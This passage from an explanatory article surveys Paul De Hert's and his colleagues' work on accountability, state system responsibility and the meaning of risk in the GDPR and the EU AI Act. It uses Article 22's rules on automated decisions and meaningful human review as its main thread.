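# Paul De Hert on accountability, risk and the risk-based approach in EU data protection and AI law

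## Who Paul De Hert is and the legal terms his work uses

Paul De Hert is a legal scholar in Brussels who works on human rights, privacy and criminal law. His work on data protection law, the rules on how organisations may use information about people, often returns to responsibility. He argues that organisations must answer for what they do with data, and that the state must answer for the whole system meant to protect people, a duty he calls system responsibility. Colleagues at his university have worked on the related question of what "risk" means in the law. He has also written with others on artificial intelligence.

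### Career and colleagues

De Hert is a full professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), where he directs a research centre on fundamental rights, and an associate professor at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, where he teaches privacy and data protection law. Between 1985 and 1992 he studied law at VUB, philosophy at the Université Libre de Bruxelles and religious sciences in Leuven. According to Católica Law's profile *Paul De Hert*, which dates from a 2025–26 fellowship, all his work shares "a rights-based approach combined with a concern for theory".

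De Hert came to data protection from the study of policing. In the 1990s he wrote on video surveillance and on cooperation between police forces, and on Tilburg University's page *dr. Paul de Hert* he counts himself among the first legal scholars anywhere to publish on CCTV. His 2000 doctorate compared the constitutional thought of the eighteenth and twentieth centuries in light of modern surveillance. Its subtitle describes liberal democracy as "hesitating between rights thinking and liberty thinking", and he is still interested in what a right adds. He founded the annual Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference (CPDP) and has co-edited yearly books on the subject since 2008. VUB's page *Paul De Hert* credits these books with helping to create data protection law as an academic discipline. In 2023 he joined the scientific committee of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights in Vienna.

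De Hert wrote or edited much of this work with others, so it matters who made which argument. His entry in the research database researchportal.be records 644 publications, and all five recent publications on his Tilburg page have co-authors or co-editors.

According to Radboud University's page *Dr R.M. Gellert (Raphaël)*, Raphaël Gellert used studies of risk and regulation to analyse data protection law in his doctoral research at VUB and is now an assistant professor in Nijmegen. Vagelis Papakonstantinou, who edited a large commentary on EU data protection law with De Hert and others, is a professor at VUB and directs its Cyber and Data Security Lab, according to VUB's page *Vagelis Papakonstantinou*. Niels van Dijk is an associate professor at VUB, where he teaches legal philosophy and legal sociology and runs a laboratory on privacy and data protection impact assessments, according to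 VUB's page *Niels Van Dijk*. According to his CPDP speaker page, Guillermo Lazcoz was a visiting doctoral student at VUB in early 2021, wrote his thesis on human oversight of automated decisions, and by 2024 was a legal researcher at CIBERER, a Spanish research centre for rare diseases.

### The GDPR in outline

The law they all write about is the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR. The EU adopted it in April 2016 to replace a 1995 directive, and it has applied since May 2018. The official text, EUR-Lex's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Even a location trace or an online identifier counts if someone could use it to single a person out. "Processing" covers nearly everything one can do with data, from collecting it to erasing it.

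When a bank uses software to decide on loans, the applicant is the data subject, the person whom the data concern. The bank is the controller, because it decides why and how the data are processed. A company that only stores files for the bank, following the bank's instructions, is a processor. If that company began to use the files for its own purposes, the law would treat it as a controller for that use. Most of the duties in the GDPR fall on the controller, so many disputes begin with an argument about who the controller is.

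Article 5(1) sets out the principles. The controller must process data lawfully, fairly and openly. Processing is lawful only if it rests on one of six legal grounds, such as the person's consent, a contract, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. The controller may collect data only for specified purposes and may not later use them for incompatible ones. It should hold no more data than it needs, keep them accurate and secure, and stop storing them in identifiable form once the purpose no longer requires it.

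Yeung and Bygrave (2021), in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, trace the principles to the "fair information practice principles" of the early 1970s, which responded to worries about mainframe computers. They also point out that such broad wording works better in an industry like nuclear power, where a small community of specialists shares an understanding of what the rules mean. The GDPR applies to almost everyone who handles personal data outside the home, and most of them will have to pay a lawyer to learn what it requires. Large technology companies can afford this far more easily than small firms can, and the vagueness may also help those companies resist individuals who try to assert their rights.

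Those rights fill the third chapter of the regulation. A data subject can ask the controller whether it holds data about them and get a copy, have errors corrected, and in some circumstances have the data erased or moved to another provider. The controller normally has one month to respond and may not charge. Few of the rights are unconditional. The right to erasure, for instance, gives way to freedom of expression. A person can stop direct marketing by objecting to it, but a company facing certain other objections may continue if it demonstrates compelling grounds. According to the preamble, data protection "is not an absolute right" and lawmakers and courts must balance it against others. So when De Hert or anyone else speaks of a rights-based approach, they can only mean that the individual has a claim the other side must answer, not that the individual always wins.

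Each member state has at least one supervisory authority, an independent public body that enforces the law. It handles complaints from the public and can investigate, order a controller to stop, and impose fines. For the most serious breaches, fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the principles are so general, these authorities also do much of the interpreting.

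### Four provisions

Accountability is an organisation's duty to comply with data protection law and to be able to show that it does. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to "be responsible for, and be able to demonstrate compliance with," the principles just described. Demonstrating compliance is the more demanding part. A bank that has never misused a file can still fall short if it cannot produce the records, policies or tests to show this.

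Article 24 makes this concrete by requiring the controller to put in place "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure, and be able to demonstrate, that its processing follows the regulation. The controller must also review those measures when necessary, and can use approved codes of conduct and certificates as part of the proof. Whether measures are appropriate depends on the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and on the "risks of varying likelihood and severity" for people's rights and freedoms. Article 5(2) does not mention risk. Article 24 introduces it as a measure of how much a controller has to do, and much of the later argument is about how far its role should extend.

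Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the exception is contract or consent, the controller must still let the person at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These decisions may not be based on health data or other sensitive categories of data, except in narrow cases.

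Human intervention therefore matters at two stages. If a person takes a real part in making the decision, Article 22 does not apply, because the decision is no longer solely automated. A person may also step in afterwards at the applicant's request. Both kinds of intervention are hard to define. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, recommends examining the authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence of the person involved. A clerk with no power to overrule the software would hardly count under that test.

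The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a related evasion in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay, and the banks formally decided whether to lend. The Court held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* recounts that the judges relied on evidence that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The ruling strengthens Article 22 of the GDPR. A year earlier, in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) had called that article an "unenforceable second-class right" that shared the fate of its predecessor in the 1995 directive.

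Under Article 35, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The controller describes the planned processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks and records how it will address them. If a high risk would remain, it must consult the supervisory authority before processing begins. Law & More's *Data protection impact assessment* lists the three cases in which the article always requires a DPIA: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive or criminal data, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. Other cases require judgement, and Utrecht University's *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, a guide for researchers, gives data about children or patients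 as examples of what can make a project high-risk. The controller itself first judges whether its plans are high-risk, which critics of the risk-based approach find hard to accept.

Some of this wording may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would let a company rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even where a human could have taken the decision, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* explains. The member states settled their position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the present definition of personal data and will next negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The 2016 wording remains the law until the two sides agree on a text and adopt it.

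### Rights and risk

The rights-based approach protects people through principles and individual rights that apply whatever the level of risk. A village bakery that keeps its cake orders in a spreadsheet must therefore give customers a copy of their data on request, just as the bank must, and it cannot refuse on the ground that cake orders have never harmed anyone. The risk-based approach adjusts duties to the likelihood and severity of harm. Under this approach, only the bank has to write an impact assessment before it begins, and it will need much stronger security than the bakery.

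The GDPR takes a risk-based approach to compliance and also aims to safeguard fundamental rights. Yeung and Bygrave treat the tension between the two as one of the main sources of confusion about the regulation. An important question is whether risk determines only how much a controller must do, or also how much protection a person gets. Few people would object to sparing a bakery some paperwork because the stakes are low, but more would object to giving its customers weaker rights for the same reason.

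### The AI Act's levels

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a much more risk-based approach. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, and sorts AI systems into what people usually describe as four levels.

The top tier consists of practices that the Act prohibits. These include social scoring and inferring employees' emotions at work, though the Act makes exceptions to the second ban for medical and safety reasons. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported that negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to add "nudifier" apps, which generate fake nude images of real people.

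The next tier down is high-risk AI systems, which the Act permits subject to strict duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because of its use. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment, and the Act's list also includes checking people's creditworthiness. The company that develops such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it.

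A third group carries transparency duties. Chatbot makers must let users know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake generally has to disclose it. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems, so the levels are less separate than the usual pyramid diagram suggests. All other systems, such as spam filters, count as minimal risk, and the Act adds no special requirements for them.

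The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots. These models can perform many tasks and be built into many products, so they don't fit easily into a scheme that sorts systems by use. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

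Under the GDPR, the bank itself assesses the risk of the processing its credit software does, whereas under the AI Act the legislature has largely decided in advance which systems are high-risk, and credit scoring is on the list. Developers of some listed systems can argue that their product poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people, as credit scoring does.

Suppose the software turns down an applicant because of a mistake in a file. The applicant loses the loan even if the bank judged the risk acceptable beforehand and the developer's documents are in order, and the supervisory authority may never have checked. In 2016, van Dijk, Rommetveit and Gellert warned in *A risk to a right?* that merging risks and rights could change the meaning of both in ways that are hard to predict. They also raised the possibility that impact assessments, as then designed, might endanger the rights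 they were meant to protect. Such a case connects De Hert's work on responsibility with his colleagues' work on risk, because it raises the questions of who must answer for harm from data and AI and whether a calculation of risk can take the place of a right.

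## Accountability of organisations and responsibility of the state

Around 2010, when the EU was preparing to replace its 1995 directive and accountability was among the proposed reforms, De Hert argued that the government should be accountable as well as the organisations that handle personal data. On this view, if a bank refuses someone a loan because of a mistake in a file, both the bank and the government should have to explain. He made this argument in a conference chapter, *From the Principle of Accountability to System Responsibility* (2011), and returned to it in *Accountability and system responsibility* (2012).

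### From the controller to the government

The principle of accountability requires a controller to give an account of its compliance, usually to a supervisory authority. De Hert wanted a broader discussion of accountability, so he drew on human rights law.

His next premise comes from a 2008 United Nations report by John Ruggie, the Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights. Ruggie was concerned with multinational companies in weaker developing states, where no law might effectively cover their abuses. Under Ruggie's framework, "Protect, Respect, Remedy", states protect people through legislation and enforcement, companies respect human rights, and victims have access to a remedy. De Hert acknowledges that Ruggie did not call for greater accountability of the companies themselves. He uses the framework to identify where protection can fail, both before and after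 harm occurs.

A UN framework doesn't bind European governments, so De Hert bases the state's obligation on the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has long held that a state can breach this article by doing too little. The state has a positive obligation, which is a duty to act to protect a right as well as not violate it itself. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen (2019), in *The Right to Communications Confidentiality in Europe*, explain how such obligations extend human rights indirectly to relations between private parties, and cite an early manuscript of De Hert's argument. A person can't sue a company under the Convention but can complain that the state failed to protect them from the company, for instance because it had no suitable law or didn't enforce the one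 it had.

De Hert holds that governments' obligations cover all three parts of Ruggie's framework. Governments must protect people from abuses by companies and other internet users, ensure that companies respect their obligations, and provide remedies that people can easily use. He concludes that governments must therefore give account too. He calls this wider duty "system responsibility".

A Dutch version of the argument appeared in *De staat van informatie*, edited by Broeders, Cuijpers and Prins (2011), a volume for the Dutch government's scientific council. According to the editors' summary, De Hert holds the state ultimately responsible for every human rights violation and argues that it meets this responsibility by using legislation and policy to force companies and others to take on their share. He complained that technology companies had largely escaped theirs because people kept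 repeating that privacy was losing importance and that regulation must not endanger innovation. In his view, citizens cannot be held responsible for a system in which the government has forgotten, or refused, to make the relevant parties do their part.

Taken literally, "every violation" goes further than the Strasbourg case law. When a company leaks a customer file, the state breaches Article 8 only if its own laws, enforcement or remedies were inadequate.

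System responsibility differs from accountability and liability. In the loan case, accountability means the bank must be able to show the supervisory authority how it keeps its files accurate. Liability means the bank may have to compensate the applicant. System responsibility concerns whether the state provided a suitable law, an authority able to enforce it, and a procedure the applicant could realistically use. The state can fail to do this even if the bank keeps perfect records and pays any compensation it owes.

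### Two cases against Finland

De Hert illustrates this with two Strasbourg judgments from 2008. In *I v Finland*, a nurse with HIV was a patient at the public hospital where she worked, and she suspected that colleagues had read her file. The hospital's system showed only the five most recent consultations and identified only the department that had made each one. She could not prove who had looked, so she lost her claim for damages in the Finnish courts. The Strasbourg Court found a violation of Article 8. The chance to sue for compensation was not enough, because Finland owed her practical protection that prevented unauthorised access to her file.

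This fits De Hert's view that compensation must never be the only solution. It also makes clearer than it usually is how the duty to demonstrate compliance matters to individuals, because the hospital had kept poor logs and the patient suffered the consequences of the missing evidence.

The case is a little too easy as a test of system responsibility, though, because the hospital was public and the state was answering for its own filing system. *K.U. v Finland* is a better test. In 1999 an unknown person placed an advertisement on a dating site in the name of a twelve-year-old boy, claiming that he was looking for an intimate relationship. A man wrote to him. The police asked the internet provider to identify the poster, the provider refused, citing confidentiality, and the Finnish courts found that they had no power to order disclosure. The government argued in Strasbourg that the boy could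 have sought damages from the provider, but the Court found this insufficient. It held that Finland had violated Article 8 because its legislature had left no way to identify the offender and bring him to justice.

In this case, the provider had a legal reason for its refusal, and there was somebody to sue, at least in theory. The fault lay in the law itself, which neither accountability nor liability would have addressed. But protecting the boy required less confidentiality for somebody else. A state that takes its protective duties seriously may therefore demand more data about internet users, and system responsibility doesn't determine how much is too much. By contrast, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Steenbruggen use the same kind of obligation to argue that states must make providers keep communications secret.

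De Hert also discusses *Armonas v Lithuania*, from the same year. A newspaper had revealed that a man had HIV, and a statutory ceiling kept the damages low. The Court objected to the ceiling. De Hert concludes that compensation, when due, should be reasonable but substantial.

These judgments support the premises of his argument better than its last step. The Court decides one complaint at a time, and it has said that it considers a general theory of the Convention's effect between private individuals neither desirable nor necessary. Scholars also disagree about that effect. Some fear that it devalues human rights, while others, such as Serge Gutwirth, find it self-evident. No judgment discussed here obliges a government to report on how its whole system of protection performs. De Hert derives that duty by reading the cases together with Ruggie, and it is best treated as his proposal for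 what the case law implies as a whole.

Positive obligations were also less settled in EU law, where data protection is now mainly regulated. Strasbourg Observers (2016) noted that EU fundamental rights law had so far concentrated on what authorities must refrain from doing. One exception is the ePrivacy Directive, which requires member states to guarantee the confidentiality of electronic communications. De Hert uses the ePrivacy directives as an example of a legislature actively confronting a new technology.

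Albert Meijer, writing in the same Dutch volume, also uses the term system responsibility but is less worried about gaps. Governments run risks whether they adopt a new technology or avoid it, so he would let them experiment under controlled conditions, including with the division of responsibilities, before they fix that division in law. De Hert's premises leave less room for this, because someone harmed during the experiment would still need an effective remedy and a party who must answer for the harm.

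### Accountability before transparency

A decade later De Hert returned to the accountability of organisations with Guillermo Lazcoz. Most legal debate about algorithms had focused on transparency, especially on whether people can demand an explanation of a decision. De Hert and Lazcoz (2022), in *When GDPR-principles blind each other*, object that the legislature put accountability rather than transparency at the core of the GDPR's principles. They admit that accountability has not yet played this role for algorithmic decisions. They read the GDPR's version of accountability as systematic and focused on process, which they think suits algorithms well.

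Their second paper of that year helps to explain the preference. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that Article 5(2) makes the controller accountable for complying with all the other data protection principles, of which transparency is only one. Transparency is also largely a means to other ends. For example, an applicant who has learned exactly how a credit score works still needs somebody with the power to change the decision.

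Accountability can turn into paperwork. *Managing Privacy through Accountability*, the volume that contains De Hert's 2012 chapter, also includes *The Meaning of 'Accountability' in the Information Privacy Context*, which treats accounts as stories about how an organisation looks after information. These stories can be tidy but untrue. Lazcoz and de Hert concede that the principle takes "a lot of restructuring and paperwork", but reply that the documents are there to prove that a responsible person controls the processing and has not handed that control away. The European Data Protection Supervisor, in a speech on accountability (EDPS, 2016), likewise said that an organisation's leadership must monitor whether its policies work and must have procedures for correcting failures.

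The strength of this reply depends on how well the checks behind it work. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, builds on Lazcoz and De Hert's work but warns of "compliance washing", in which controllers put formal compliance ahead of safeguarding people. An example would be a human reviewer who approves whatever the computer produces.

### What is wrong with Article 22

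Lazcoz and de Hert complain that Article 22 is an unenforceable second-class right. They first point to its predecessor in the 1995 directive, a pioneering rule that authorities rarely enforced and companies easily evaded. The present article has such broad exceptions that the legal scholar Maja Brkan compared it to Swiss cheese, and hardly any court had interpreted it by 2022. Its key word, "solely", is also vague. If the briefest human glance at a decision were enough to make it no longer solely automated, the article would offer almost no protection.

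Controllers have an incentive to add a cursory human review, because the GDPR's special duties to tell people about automated decisions and the logic behind them no longer apply once a human takes part in the decision. Applicants also have no right to find out whether a human was involved. Lazcoz and de Hert would extend the information duties to decisions with human involvement.

"Unenforceable" is still too strong, as the paper's own examples show. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery platform, €2.6 million over discriminatory algorithms that managed its riders. Among other violations, the company had relied on the contract exception in Article 22 without putting in place the safeguards that go with it. In cases about Uber and Ola, Amsterdam judges had also begun to ask whether human involvement was meaningful. The paper is therefore more hopeful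 in its body than in its abstract, and concludes that meaningful human intervention *can* be enforced.

Lazcoz and de Hert's other example is SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to look for fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. Several civil society organisations challenged it, and in February 2020 the Hague District Court held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the Convention. The court found that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, so it did not need to decide whether SyRI made automated decisions in the GDPR's sense. Lazcoz and de Hert infer that whether a decision interferes with privacy depends on its effect, not on whether a human was involved. The case also fits De Hert's older argument, since the court held the state to account for the law that made the system possible.

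### A human in the decision or a human on request

For decisions that seriously affect people, Lazcoz and de Hert distinguish two arrangements.

Article 22(1) calls for a human "in the loop", who must take part before the decision takes effect, for example where only an official may reject a social security application. The authors follow the guidelines of the European data protection authorities and read this as a general prohibition on fully automated decisions, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Under the exceptions for contract and consent in Article 22(2), a human need only be involved afterwards, on request. For instance, a computer may refuse a customer a credit card, and a member of staff reviews the case if the customer asks.

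The second arrangement mainly serves the right to contest a decision, and the authors consider it the weaker one. They cite the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who observed that people need resources to challenge a decision, and that those who wrongly received a benefit have no reason to complain. Review on request will therefore catch only some errors and will favour people who were already better placed.

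In both arrangements the intervention has to be meaningful. The guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and to consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who intervenes on request must also consider whatever the affected person adds. Brkan, however, doubts that a person can review a decision in depth when the software has compared the applicant with patterns in a large amount of other people's data.

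Lazcoz and de Hert look for the purpose of human intervention in the preparatory documents of the 1995 directive. One worry was that people would lose influence over decisions about them, which would instead rest on their "data shadow". Another was that decision-makers would defer to software. The European Commission warned in 1992 that a person might give too much weight to software that looks objective and incontrovertible, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". They think lawyers have neglected this second worry, and they want to treat human intervention less as an individual right and more as part of the controller's accountability. A bank, for example, should have to show that its clerk did more than rubber-stamp the software's output, rather than leaving the applicant to discover otherwise.

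### Testing the reviewer

The Commission's warning is also the best-known objection to relying on humans at all. People tend to defer to machines (automation bias), so a person added to the process may simply approve the machine's decision. Lazcoz and de Hert accept that this happens. They answer that human intervention "will not work without human governance", and propose the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) as the instrument.

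The DPIA has a practical advantage over Article 22. The provision that requires a DPIA for extensive automated evaluation omits the word "solely", so a bank can't avoid the assessment by saying its software only supports decisions. The bank must record how far humans are involved and at what stage, and the assessment should then establish whether they contribute anything.

The authors disagree on how to establish it with Guido Noto La Diega, who wants to judge each decision separately. One decision provides very little evidence. If a clerk confirms a refusal, the clerk may have deferred to the software or may have agreed with it. A thousand files, with the time spent on each and the reasons given for departing from the score, would provide much more. The DPIA can also cover incentives. Giovanni Sartor and Francesca Lagioia warned that humans are unlikely to review a decision properly if the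 review costs more than the decision seems to be worth, and training will not fix that.

If the assessment shows that the reviewers only repeat the software's output, or that their changes make decisions neither fairer nor more accurate, the controller should first try another division of labour. For example, the software could find general patterns while the human considers the individual's circumstances. If nothing works, the decisions legally count as solely automated, and the controller must stop making them unless one of the exceptions applies.

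The proposal has weaknesses, several of which the authors admit. The DPIA is mainly a self-assessment, so the organisation judges the quality of its own reviewers, even though it would have to shut down its system if they fell short. The GDPR requires controllers to consult the affected people only "where appropriate" and to repeat the assessment only "where necessary". The authors give no figure or threshold for meaningfulness. They call for new guidelines and describe their approach as trial and error. If meaningful human intervention proves impossible, they argue, the law should provide something better. Levitina would add an assessment of the reviewers themselves, including their qualifications and performance, because the GDPR sets no quality standard for them. All this still depends on the state, because a supervisory authority has to ask for the results.

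### Oversight in the AI Act

Lazcoz and de Hert, writing when the AI Act was still a 2021 proposal, welcomed its rules on human oversight. Article 22 of the GDPR deals with a system once it is in use, when it may be too late for a reviewer to understand it. The proposal applied earlier, requiring the developer of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people could interpret its output, override it and stay alert to automation bias. The developer would pass on details of these measures, and the organisation using the system would have to draw on those details for its DPIA. In turn, if a bank found that its staff could not effectively oversee the software, it could tell the developer, who had to monitor the product after sale.

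Lazcoz and de Hert saw this as the same idea they had found in the GDPR, with accountability now extending to the people who build the system. However, they noticed that the proposal's article on users' obligations omitted the preamble's statement that human overseers should have competence, training and authority. The adopted Act does require this, as Levitina notes. Lazcoz and de Hert were also uneasy about using oversight to catch the dangers that remain after all other safeguards, since it is questionable whether a human can make up for a flawed machine.

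### Two ways to rewrite Article 22

In a 2021 European Law Blog post, the pair called for a "radical rewriting" of Article 22, and their 2022 paper suggests wording. The article would cover decisions based on automated processing "without meaningful human intervention", instead of those based "solely" on automated processing. The right to human intervention on request would become a right to *meaningful* human intervention. Much of this is already in the authorities' guidelines, but a controller can dispute a guideline more easily than the text of a regulation.

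The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would instead widen the contract exception. Under Lazcoz and de Hert's wording, a bank whose clerk approves every score would fall under the prohibition. Under the Commission's wording, the bank could remove the clerk whenever the decision is necessary for the contract, and offer human intervention only to customers who ask. This would allow more decisions made without a human, which Lazcoz and de Hert think should be the exception.

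The Commission's route has some merit. An openly automated refusal at least gives the applicant a right to information and a right to contest it, and the applicant can lose both when a bank employs a token reviewer. But the applicant still has to start the challenge, and Binns's objection applies fully. The member states still have to negotiate the proposal with the European Parliament, so for now the word "solely" stays in the law, undefined.

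## What risk means in data protection law

The GDPR doesn't define "risk". It usually refers to risk "to the rights and freedoms of natural persons". In *What could possibly go wrong?*, Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi (2025) infer from the regulation's text that this covers possible bad consequences for individuals, such as discrimination, identity theft or financial loss, but not benefits.

It is still unclear whether the controller is estimating the chance that somebody gets hurt, the chance that the processing breaks the law, or something harder to measure, such as damage to a right. Raphaël Gellert worked on this problem from 2015 to 2020, and most of the theory below is his.

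### Rights when the risk is low

The dispute began while the EU was negotiating the GDPR. Supporters of "big data" wanted the law to regulate the collection of data less and its use more, and to let companies manage the resulting risk of harm. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of the national supervisory authorities, objected in its *Statement on the role of a risk-based approach* (2014) that people were "increasingly and wrongly" presenting the approach as an alternative to established rights and principles.

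According to the statement, a person's rights must be just as strong and the basic principles must stay the same when the processing carries little risk. Only the controller's compliance measures, such as impact assessments, security and record-keeping, may vary with the risk. A controller with small, simple, low-risk processing can omit some of them, but it must still document its processing to some extent and be able to demonstrate compliance.

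The Working Party also wanted risk to be understood broadly, including effects on society such as a loss of trust. It excluded the controller's interests from the estimate. Profit does not make a use of data less risky for people, though the controller's interests do matter when it has to show a legal ground for the processing.

Rights and compliance measures are harder to separate than the statement suggests. Quelle (2018), in *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation*, notes that the Working Party overlooked a tension between adjustable measures and the right of access. For example, a company that is allowed to keep less detailed records because its processing is low-risk may have less to show a customer who asks. Quelle also mentions a train passenger who requested her travel data only so that her employer would reimburse her commute. The right was useful to her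 even though nothing had gone wrong with the data.

### Regulating risks and regulating through risk

Gellert's *Data protection: a risk regulation?* (2015) analysed data protection as a legal framework for regulating risks, whereas lawyers had usually explained it as a way of protecting informational privacy. On this view, data protection resembles the law on chemicals or nuclear safety, in which the legislature identifies a dangerous activity and sets conditions for it. The description fits parts of the 1995 directive well. The Working Party cited the directive's stricter rules for sensitive data as an early example of a risk-based approach.

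In regulation *through* risk, organisations use risk analysis to work out what they have to do. A legislature that restricts the use of medical records because they are sensitive is regulating a risk. It regulates through risk if it instead tells each hospital to estimate the danger and choose its own precautions. Gellert hypothesised that the risk-based approach rests on a shift from regulating risks to regulating through risk, towards what he called "the risk management of everything", and he discussed the dangers of that shift.

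He then considered the precautionary principle as an alternative. In environmental law, it allows authorities to act against a serious threat before the science is certain. A precautionary rule might stop a city from testing face recognition in its streets even if nobody could yet quantify the harm. Gellert offered only tentative answers on how the principle would work for data, but his argument allows someone to accept that data protection regulates risks without accepting that controllers should calculate them.

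Vargas and De Gregorio find that European risk regulation for digital technology is moving away from the precautionary principle. It relies less on scientific evidence and more on constitutional values such as fundamental rights and democracy.

### Two approaches that both manage risk

Gellert argued in *We Have Always Managed Risks in Data Protection Law* (2016) that the risk-based and rights-based approaches, which many people saw as direct opposites, have much in common. Both aim to manage the risks of data processing through two balancing tests, and both attach measures for reducing risk, which lawyers call safeguards, to the second test.

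The risk-based and rights-based approaches differ in when the balancing happens. The risk-based approach weighs each processing operation in its context, whereas the rights-based approach manages risk "from the outset once and for all". For example, a company may not reuse data for an incompatible purpose. On the rights-based approach, the legislature has already weighed the usefulness of such reuse against people's interests, and the company can't redo that assessment. On a purely risk-based approach, the company would compare the benefits and harms of each new use and could go ahead if the harm looked small enough.

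Case-by-case judgement can fit situations that no legislature foresaw, but it makes protection less predictable and lets a party with an interest in the result do the weighing. Gellert's comparison shows that rights involve trade-offs too, so critics can't dismiss risk management merely because it involves them.

"Once and for all" slightly oversimplifies the GDPR, though. A company that relies on its legitimate interests must still balance them against the interests of the people concerned. The Working Party also pointed out that words such as "adequate" and "necessary" had always made the principles adjustable. Gellert's claim about balancing led to an exchange with the legal scholar Bart van der Sloot in the same journal in 2017. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) lists this exchange as part of a lively debate.

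### Risk as compliance risk

Gellert next turned to an oddity in Article 35 of the GDPR that Quelle had noticed in 2015. A likely high risk to people's "rights and freedoms" triggers the DPIA, but the same sentence requires the controller to assess the impact on "the protection of personal data", which seems to be a different thing.

Gellert (2017), in *Why the GDPR Risk-Based Approach is About Compliance Risk*, proposed a way to connect compliance with risks to people's rights. He continued this work in *Understanding the notion of risk in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018), which focuses on Article 35. On his reading, the controller estimates how likely its processing is to breach the GDPR and how serious the breach would be. Violations of people's rights are treated as consequences of poor compliance, and they become greater as compliance weakens. For example, a bank that never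 updates its files is likely to breach the principle of accuracy, and one consequence is that people miss out on loans they should have had.

The advantage of this reading is that the principles apply in every case, as the Working Party wanted, and controllers still have to manage the risks they create. The full title of the 2017 paper calls the focus on compliance "not a bad thing".

Some of the disagreement over "compliance risk" may be about words. Kloza and colleagues use the term in its usual business sense, the danger that a company will be fined or embarrassed, and say that the GDPR is not directly concerned with it. Gellert uses it to mean consequences for the people whose data the company holds.

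Kloza and colleagues report an objection, apparently Katerina Demetzou's, that reducing risk to the chance of non-compliance fits neither what the GDPR says about risk nor the purpose that risk serves in it. The GDPR's articles refer to risks to rights and freedoms, and people can be harmed even when the controller follows the rules. For example, thieves may get into a database that the controller had secured as well as the law could reasonably demand. It is hard to say where that harm belongs if risk means only compliance risk.

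Gellert's partial answer is that dealing with possible violations of people's rights helps determine what compliance means in practice. A controller that sees a serious danger to people and ignores it has probably not taken "appropriate" measures. But the controller then needs some idea of the harm before it can tell whether it complies, so compliance is no longer an independent yardstick. Gellert's reading works better as an explanation of why a DPIA must start from the principles than as a complete definition of risk.

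### An invented example

Suppose a company uses software to rank CVs and reject the weakest, and the software wrongly rejects 200 of 10,000 applicants. The company adds safeguards and the number falls to 100, so the likelihood of a wrongful rejection drops from 2% to 1%. If the company scores risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, and a wrongful rejection is as severe as before, the score halves.

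That is a real improvement for a hundred people, but it doesn't settle whether the processing is lawful. If the company had no legal ground to use the CVs it trained the tool on, using them was unlawful regardless of how many errors the tool makes.

The score also does not show who the remaining 100 wrongly rejected applicants are. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied, and the original 200 errors were split evenly between them. If 90 of the remaining 100 are women, the error rate has fallen from 2% to 1.8% for women and from 2% to 0.2% for men. Women are now nine times as likely as men to be wrongly rejected, even though the overall risk score has halved.

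Each of the hundred people keeps the right to access and correct her data, and may also be able to contest the rejection if no person took a meaningful part in it. The company can't reply that such errors are now rare, because the error has already happened in her case.

Compensation is less certain. Kloza and colleagues explain that the Court of Justice requires actual damage as well as an infringement of the GDPR, and that a controller escapes liability if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. An applicant who would have lost the job to somebody else anyway may struggle to prove that she lost a salary.

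Gellert's compliance risk works better for this example than the score alone, because the company would have to start with the principles, including lawfulness, fairness and accuracy. The assessment is still a forecast about thousands of applicants. A supervisory authority or a court must decide whether the company infringed the law in a particular case.

### Whether a right can be at risk

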